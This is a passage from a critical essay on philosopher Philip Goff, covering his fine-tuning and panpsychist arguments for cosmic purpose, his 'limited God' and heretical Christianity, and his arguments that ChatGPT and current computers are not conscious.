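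Rodney Holder gives a more technical answer to the charge. He holds that our universe couldn't have had different constants, because they are part of what makes it this universe, so more universes make it more likely that ours exists. Goff replies that this doesn't fit the version of the multiverse that physicists most often use to explain fine-tuning. In that version, space as a whole keeps expanding at an enormous rate, but some regions slow down and become "bubble universes", and random processes fix their constants. The region that became our universe could have ended up with other constants, so our universe could have been lifeless. Graham Oppy, another critic, accepts the charge if there was a "cosmic roll of the dice" of this kind.

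I think Goff has the stronger case in this exchange, but it doesn't give his argument all the support it needs. Friederich (2018) examined two similar puzzles where inferring many cases from one lucky one seems fine, and found that both had independent evidence for the other cases. If physicists found independent evidence for a multiverse with varied constants, that evidence would also undermine the argument for purpose, as White accepts. Goff answers that there is no direct evidence that the constants vary between bubbles. He adds that fine-tuning is evidence against such variation, since our bubble is more likely to allow life if some cosmic purpose gave every bubble the same constants.

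His co-authors aren't persuaded. Geraint Lewis favours the multiverse, although he calls it "barely a hypothesis", and Luke Barnes favours traditional theism. They agree on the physics, but they and Goff each defend a different explanation of it in the same paper.

### Why pain goes with avoidance

The book's second argument for purpose concerns psycho-physical harmony, the fit between how experiences feel and what creatures do. Animals avoid pain, which feels bad, and seek pleasure, which feels good. Goff argues that this fit needs explaining, even though it seems obvious, because we can imagine a creature that enjoys being burned but still pulls its hand out of the fire. It would survive as well as we do, since natural selection acts on behaviour regardless of how it feels.

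Goff thinks that consciousness affects behaviour, but this alone doesn't explain why pain pushes animals away from its cause instead of towards it. His solution is pan-agentialism, the view that all matter, even a particle, is by nature disposed to respond rationally to its experience. On this view, a particle's experience inclines it to do one thing, and it does it without weighing up options, so its behaviour looks to physicists like obedience to a law. Animals have richer experiences and so can respond in more complicated ways.

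In passages quoted by *Book Review*, on a philosophy of education website, Goff writes that fine-tuning and "rational matter need each other", and that without fine-tuning, rational matter could never evolve into organisms that understand anything. He says the wave function, which physicists use to describe the state of a quantum system, fine-tuned the universe. He describes the wave function as conscious and aware of the future consequences of its options.

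This argument seems weaker to me than the one from fine-tuning. A functionalist will say there is no coincidence to explain, because a state counts as pain only if it makes us avoid damage. Even someone who accepts the puzzle might say that Goff has named the harmony and made it a basic feature of matter without explaining it. A dualist could just as easily add a law that pain tends to produce avoidance. In 2009, Goff himself made this kind of complaint about panpsychists' extra laws.

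### Purpose without the Omni-God

Goff rejects the Omni-God because of suffering. He responds mainly to Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher who argues that a world without danger would contain no real courage or compassion. Goff accepts that this would be a loss. But he thinks that just as a doctor may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, a creator has no right to let hurricanes kill people so that others can face serious moral choices. Swinburne reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement* and has debated the problem of evil with Goff.

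Some theists say we can't expect to understand God's reasons. Goff replies that this view would prevent them from using fine-tuning as evidence for God, because if we have no idea what God would do, we can't say whether God would create life.

Thomas Nagel has suggested another account of purpose, in which laws of nature have goals built into them, so that the universe tends towards life without any mind directing it. An evil God would explain the suffering in the world but, Goff objects, not the good. A good designer with limited powers would explain both, but would add something supernatural to the physical universe. In 2023 Goff therefore preferred cosmopsychism, which he had already used against the combination problem. If the universe is itself a conscious mind with its own goals, it needs no outside designer.

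Parrish (2022) had already argued in *Philip Goff's Cosmopsychism* that such a theory is a version of theism and no simpler than belief in a perfect God. Goff has since moved closer to the first of these claims. In the 2025 paper he defends a "limited pantheism", in which God *is* the universe. This God could choose the values of the constants but not the basic structure of physics, and can't interfere once the universe exists. Goff admits that these limits have no further explanation and make the theory slightly more complex. They also look ad hoc, since they leave God just enough power to explain fine-tuning but too little to be blamed for natural disasters such as hurricanes.

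Goff's *Philosophy Now* article *A God of Limited Power* describes a God who knew that evolution would be "messy and unpleasant" but had no other way to create intelligent life. In *A Response to Philip Goff's 'Limited God Hypothesis'*, Woolfe (2024) asks whether a good God would have chosen to create life at all. The question is awkward for Goff because, if it is wrong to harm some creatures for the sake of a greater good, it isn't obvious why a limited God may do so when the alternative is an empty universe. Goff could say that the victims wouldn't otherwise have existed, but he would then have to explain why their rights matter less than those of the patient in the hospital.

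### From fictionalism to "heretical" Christianity

In *Aeon*, Goff says that he became an atheist at 14 and remained a happy one for 25 years, but he was already a churchgoer of sorts during that time. In *Coming Out as a Liberal Christian*, probably written in about 2013, he announces that he has "recently found religion" after what he calls a 21-year break. That break also began when he was 14. He didn't believe in a supernatural person or in the bodily resurrection of Jesus. He called himself a fictionalist, meaning that he treated Christian teaching as metaphor, and he valued churches for helping people live in awareness of goodness and for feeding the hungry.

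He defended religion without belief again in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2019. Why Evolution Is True's *Religious fictionalism* (2019) attacked the article for advising people to pretend, and accused Goff of thinking that only worship could provide a sense of community. In a reply quoted in Why Evolution Is True's follow-up post, Goff said he had never claimed this and didn't believe it.

*Should panpsychists be Christians?* (July 2023) is Goff's response to Joanna Leidenhag, who thinks that panpsychists' demand for an explanation of the mind leads naturally to a demand for an explanation of the whole universe. Goff answered that panpsychists can make the first demand without making the second. In October 2024, he published "My leap across the chasm" in *Aeon*, announcing that he now thought a "heretical" form of Christianity might be true. According to Footnotes2Plato's *Renewing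 Religion Dialogue with Philip Goff and Brendan Graham Dempsey* (2025), this change happened separately from his acceptance of panpsychism, though he now finds that each view sheds light on the other.

Goff's Christianity is heretical partly because of what he leaves out. He said in Big Think's *Is the universe conscious?* that he doesn't believe in the virgin birth or an all-powerful God, and thinks much of the Bible is wrong. He grew up thinking that Christianity was about Jesus taking the punishment for our sins, but in the Eastern Church he found the idea that God wants to become one with the physical universe, including us. This fits the mystical experiences he takes seriously, in which the boundary between a person and everything else seems to disappear. He also thinks God's limited power helps explain why God would become human. Perhaps a timeless God can share eternal life with us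 only by first sharing our life in time.

Goff describes faith as hope, trust and a decision to live something out, and he doesn't think it requires certainty or even belief. He treats life after death as a reasonable hope, because we don't know what a limited God can do. He is writing a book called *Heresy* about how people can use religion without accepting all its doctrines.

Reviewers of *Why?* tended to accept part of the argument. A 2023 review on popsciencebooks gave the book five stars and found the case against the multiverse convincing, but warned readers that they probably wouldn't agree with Goff completely. Samuel McKee, reviewing it for ISCAST, praised Goff's attempt to justify panpsychism within a scientific framework. Mind Matters, which is sympathetic to theism, saw little of substance in the theory and thought it still needed "something like a god piloting the universe".

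The same site objected to his Christianity, arguing that the New Testament's writers generally meant what they said. APA Blog's *Philip Goff's Pan Optimism* (2025) called Goff "a proselytizer", but for panpsychism more than for Christianity. A reader commenting on Psybertron's *Heretic or Mainstream?* raised what may be the hardest problem: a God of limited power seems hard to reconcile with the intervention of Jesus, which involves a supernatural presence in the physical world. The problem is worse for the God described in the 2025 paper, who can't interfere with the universe after creating it. If God is the universe, becoming human might not count as interference, but Goff would then need to explain what makes Jesus different from anyone else.

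## How Goff came to comment on AI consciousness

### Calculators, brains and addition

Goff came to AI through an old puzzle about arithmetic. On 17 December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *Can Calculators Add? Can Brains Add?* on his blog. In it he asks whether a machine that gives the right answers is doing what we do when we think, though the post isn't about AI.

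If a calculator that can only handle numbers below 100 displays 2 when someone types in 1 + 1, we say that it adds. Goff borrows a rival function, "quus", from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 100, but gives 5 when either is above 100. For 150 and 20, plus gives 170 and quus gives 5, but nobody can enter 150 on this calculator, so everything it does fits both functions. Goff concludes that there is no fact about which one it computes, not just that we can't find out.

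A better calculator doesn't solve the problem, because every calculator has some number too big for it, and we can define a new version of quus with that number as the limit. Brains are finite too, so if mathematical thought were only the physical functioning of a brain, there would be no fact about whether you were adding or "quadding". Goff thinks there certainly is such a fact, since you know that you mean addition. He concludes that mathematical thought isn't reducible to the brain's physical functioning.

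When Goff shared the post again in his newsletter in spring 2026, Hackett replied in *Kripke and the tortoise* that no definition fixes what "add" means, for a machine or a mind. You can explain adding as starting from one number and counting out the other, but then you have to explain counting. At some point, people just agree that nothing is wrong with how someone is doing it. By that standard a calculator can add too, because we can check its outputs, program and buttons until nobody has a reason to deny it. Goff would probably say that he knows from the inside what he means. Hackett thinks a private feeling doesn't help, because you would still need a way to tell that you had picked out the right one.

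As with pain, Goff starts from something he finds evident when he looks inward. But even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, because it applies equally to brains and calculators. The physical functioning of your brain doesn't determine whether you are adding, yet you are, so the same being true of a computer can't show that it has no thoughts. A commenter on the original post, who signs as DM, made the related point that calculators have no beliefs about what they are doing, but an electronic duplicate of a person would seem to have the same ones we do.

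### Robots and moral concern

Goff spoke about machines more directly with Lex Fridman, a podcaster who builds robots and feels attached to them even though he doesn't think they are conscious. The conversation came out in February 2022, but they recorded it the day after Goff talked to Joe Rogan, in November 2021 at the latest, which was before the calculator post.

Fridman asked whether we would one day think it wrong to turn off a robot. Goff answered that this depends on whether the robot is conscious, because he takes consciousness to be the basis of moral concern. He imagined a version of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, that talks about its hopes and fears but feels nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie, and Goff was inclined to say that it would have no moral rights and that turning it off wouldn't be murder. He mentioned that the philosopher Geoff Lee thinks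 zombies should have equal rights.

On the harder question of how anyone would know whether a machine is conscious, Goff cited a problem raised by the philosopher Ned Block. When people are in pain, certain cells fire in their brains, and this firing plays a role, such as making them cry out and pull away. In humans the cells and the role always go together, so experiments on humans can't show which of them matters for pain. A silicon duplicate of a person would have the role without the cells. Goff suspected that the robots of the time weren't conscious, because he thought all the reasonable theories would agree on that. But he said he had "no idea" how to tell zombies from conscious beings in general.

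Goff said we could tell conscious beings from zombies if consciousness brought new causes into the brain that don't reduce to the underlying chemistry and physics, which philosophers call strong emergence. We could recognise conscious beings by these extra causes, because zombies would be mechanisms that only did what physics and their programming made them do. Goff said this would be "really reassuring" but might not be true, and that a panpsychist doesn't have to believe it. Eighteen months later he used the idea to argue that ChatGPT isn't conscious.

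### "ChatGPT can't think"

Goff set out his main case in May 2023, in an article titled "ChatGPT can't think". It concerns large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand something, in the everyday sense, is to grasp a truth consciously.
2. Consciousness evolved, so it must have changed how animals behave.
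3. It could only do this if the conscious regions of the brain behave in ways that known physics and chemistry can't predict.
4. Known physics could in principle predict everything a large language model does.
5. So a large language model isn't conscious, and doesn't understand anything.

Goff begins with understanding because Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test. In Goff's version, a computer passes if it fools 70 per cent of judges in a five-minute conversation. (Turing actually predicted that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.) Goff accepts that, in a purely behavioural sense of "understanding", the computer Deep Blue knew more about chess strategy than any human when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But he thinks the word also has an everyday sense that requires consciousness. That seems a fair account of one way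 people use the word, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT lacks consciousness, which Goff has to show in the rest of his argument.

Natural selection also preserves useless by-products, which weakens the claim about evolution. The heart thumps as it pumps blood, for example, but the thump does nothing for the animal. Consciousness could likewise be a by-product of useful brain activity. Goff finds it crazy to suppose that consciousness does nothing. He told Fridman that his own conscious thoughts were causing the words he was saying.

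Most physicalists agree with him about that but don't think it requires new physics. If pain is a physical state of the brain, then pain makes you pull your hand from the fire whenever that state does, and known physics can predict the whole process. Natural selection can favour pain because it can favour the brain state. Goff argues in his books that pain can't be such a state, so his argument about ChatGPT works only for readers who have already rejected physicalism.

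Goff's own theory also gives consciousness an effect on behaviour without new physics. If Russellian monism is true, consciousness already does everything that physicists describe. He explained this to Fridman by comparing physics to software and consciousness to hardware. Microsoft Word can run on a laptop or a desktop, but it doesn't follow that the desktop does nothing. He said that "physics in a sense is complete", because it describes what everything does at the fundamental level. If his 2024 version of cosmopsychism is true, neuroscientists would find nothing unusual in the conscious regions of a brain, because new conscious subjects don't change how matter behaves.

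These views don't flatly contradict the 2023 article, because physics could be complete for particles while large conscious systems have further powers. But Goff needs a reason to expect such powers, and Russellian monism was appealing partly because it allowed consciousness to matter without them.

Sean Carroll rejects the prediction. Brains are made of ordinary atoms, and physicists have tested the laws governing those atoms extremely well, so he thinks we should be very confident that nothing in the brain departs from those laws. Goff replies that we don't know enough about brains to say. He writes in the article that scientists understand the brain's basic chemistry and something of what its larger regions do, but are "almost clueless" about how the cells produce those functions. Each pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

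Carroll has the stronger argument. Goff's figures show that brain scans could have missed a departure from known physics, but Carroll's confidence comes from experiments on particles, and such a departure would require particles to behave differently inside a head. Goff told Fridman that his Durham colleague Nancy Cartwright thinks physicists generalise too readily from very specific conditions. If she is right, particles could behave differently in the brain, though her view isn't evidence that they do.

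Few people would dispute that known physics could predict what a language model does. Goff admits that the processing is too complex for us to follow fully, but engineers build computers from parts that behave predictably. He can't infer from this that the model isn't conscious, because he thinks electrons are conscious, and he told Fridman that a particle's consciousness is "very simple and hence it behaves in predictable ways". At most, then, predictability rules out the kind of consciousness that animals have. The point about evolution doesn't establish even that, because language models didn't evolve by natural selection. Even if nature could only make animals conscious by giving consciousness new effects, engineers might still make something conscious by accident.

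Goff calls his prediction about brains a "bet", which is too weak to support his claim in the next paragraph that "we can confidently assert that ChatGPT is not conscious". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that AI consciousness in the near term might be impossible, "but not obviously so". He points out that Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, argued in a 2017 article with two collaborators that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming calls sweeping statements on either side "dubious" and suspects that they are shorthand for moral attitudes to AI.

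### What panpsychism implies for machines

Goff thinks electrons are conscious but denies that ChatGPT is. These views are compatible because panpsychism by itself doesn't settle whether AI is conscious. In a post called *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?*, the philosopher Robert Long answers "surprisingly little". Panpsychists still have to find out which collections of conscious particles have an experience of their own. Long calls this the "Pretty Hard Problem", to distinguish it from the hard problem of why there is any consciousness at all. Physicalists and dualists have a version of this problem too. Physicalists need to know which physical states are conscious states, and dualists need to know which physical states accompany them. Long therefore warns against concluding that AI must be at least as likely to be conscious as panpsychism is to be true.

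Some philosophers think panpsychism even counts against computers being conscious. Arvan and Maley, in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* (2022), start from the difference between analogue and digital representation. A glass thermometer represents a higher temperature with a taller column of liquid, while a digital one changes "72" to "73", which is no bigger as a numeral. Brains seem at least partly analogue, because neurons in the inner ear, for example, fire faster as a sound gets louder. Experience seems analogue too, since the sound you hear also gets louder.

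Arvan and Maley argue that if physical quantities such as charge come with tiny experiences, and these make up our own, then the brain must somehow combine them into a coherent whole by working with the quantities themselves. A digital computer uses those quantities only to register whether a voltage counts as a one or a zero. The tiny experiences inside it would remain scrambled, and it would have no coherent experience except briefly and by chance.

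They present this conclusion only as conditional, and acknowledge that researchers still debate how far brains are analogue. Even if brains produce coherent experience in an analogue way, it might be possible to produce it in other ways. They also discuss the version of panpsychism in which small minds make up large ones, whereas Goff now starts from a conscious universe. His theory needs a law specifying which physical conditions create a new subject, and that law could in principle cover some computers.

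Goff has looked to integrated information theory for help with this. In April 2025 he told Tim Ferriss that if the theory is true, computers "anything like what we currently have" won't be conscious, because they don't integrate information much. Removing a few transistors from a computer may lose only a little information, but removing a small piece of brain loses far more, because what the brain stores depends more on the connections between its parts. Some of the theory's leading proponents also conclude that today's digital computers aren't conscious.

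This is a better argument than the one from 2023 because it doesn't require a departure from known physics. But it depends on a disputed theory, and Goff presented it as a conditional. The two arguments also differ on which machines could be conscious. According to Arvan and Maley, Christof Koch, one of the theory's main proponents, thinks that hardware built on the brain's design principles might have enough integration to feel something. Known physics could presumably predict such a machine's behavior, so it wouldn't be conscious by the reasoning of the 2023 article.

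### The pause and the "premature" fear

In the May 2023 article, Goff also said he fully supported the recent call for a pause in AI development to deal with safety concerns. Tens of thousands of people had signed it, including Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Goff gave fraud as an example of the dangers, but he summed up his overall view as "Scary, but not that scary." He considered it "premature" to argue that near-term descendants of the AI systems of the time would be superintelligent and therefore a major threat to humanity. In his view, large language models weren't intelligent at all, only trained to look intelligent.

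On 1 December 2026, Fleming wrote of "staggering advances in mathematics" in the preceding weeks and said that we now live among "alien intelligences". He added that AI models have developed abilities that we firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago.

None of this shows that AI is conscious, so it doesn't refute Goff's main claim. But it does make his reassurance about superintelligence look weak. That reassurance was already flawed in 2023, because a zombie, as he defines it, behaves exactly like a person and would be exactly as dangerous. Whether an AI system threatens us depends on what it can do, and it can be capable without having feelings, as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov.

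### Artificial life and Goff's latest position

As AI became a public subject, people in the field began inviting Goff to talk about it. He lists recorded appearances at the Sana Labs AI summit in July 2023, on *Machine Learning Street Talk* in June 2024, on a panel about AI and culture at Calvin University in April 2025, and on a podcast about panpsychism and AI that June.

They spoke in Hunger for Wholeness' *Will There Ever Be Conscious AI with Philip Goff (Part 2)*, after *Why?* came out. Goff told her that more complex computation will only produce more complex mechanisms, because consciousness is the "flesh and blood" of the world, not an abstract pattern of information. For the same reason, he doubts that uploading your mind to a computer would preserve your consciousness. He worries that people will one day upload themselves, expecting a utopia online, and destroy their consciousness.

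He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, though, since he doesn't believe that a soul is added at conception. He thinks researchers should aim for something like an artificial living system, perhaps starting with one about as complex as a bacterium. At a tech dinner, the other guests predicted that artificial general intelligence would take 10 to 100 years to build, and Goff said "maybe 5,000 years". He explained to Delio that he meant AI that consciously understands reality. Progress in what AI can do therefore doesn't count against his figure, and it isn't clear what evidence could without a way to detect consciousness.

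If consciousness is the stuff of the physical world, as Goff holds, then computer chips consist of it just as much as neurons do. He may be right that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, but he still needs to explain why living matter can form a conscious whole and silicon can't. He didn't give Delio a reason, although integrated information theory would be one candidate.

Anil Seth has reached a similar view without relying on panpsychism. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In a TED talk that April, he called conscious AI very unlikely and a bad idea, according to Kossowska's *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk* (2026). His agreement with Goff supports Long's point that a person's view of what consciousness is doesn't determine their view about machines.

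Goff and Seth discussed the question in "Is AI Conscious?", a conversation Goff posted in his newsletter five days after he shared the calculator argument again, according to the listing in Reletter's *Philip's Substack*. It was roughly their fourth public discussion and the first between just the two of them. In his introduction, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in April 2026 as *Is AI Conscious?*, Goff wrote that the conversation had surprised him and kept him thinking for a long time afterwards, but he didn't say what had surprised him.

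He discussed AI again on the podcast Eye on A.I., in the episode *How Modern Science Got Consciousness Wrong From the Start*, available by late June 2026. The publisher's description calls his answer to whether a large language model could ever be conscious a "careful, well-reasoned no". It attributes this answer to his view that consciousness is closer to the physical substance of reality than to abstract computation, the same reason he gave Delio. It also lists why natural selection made us conscious, the starting point of his 2023 case against ChatGPT, among the "genuine open mysteries in his field".
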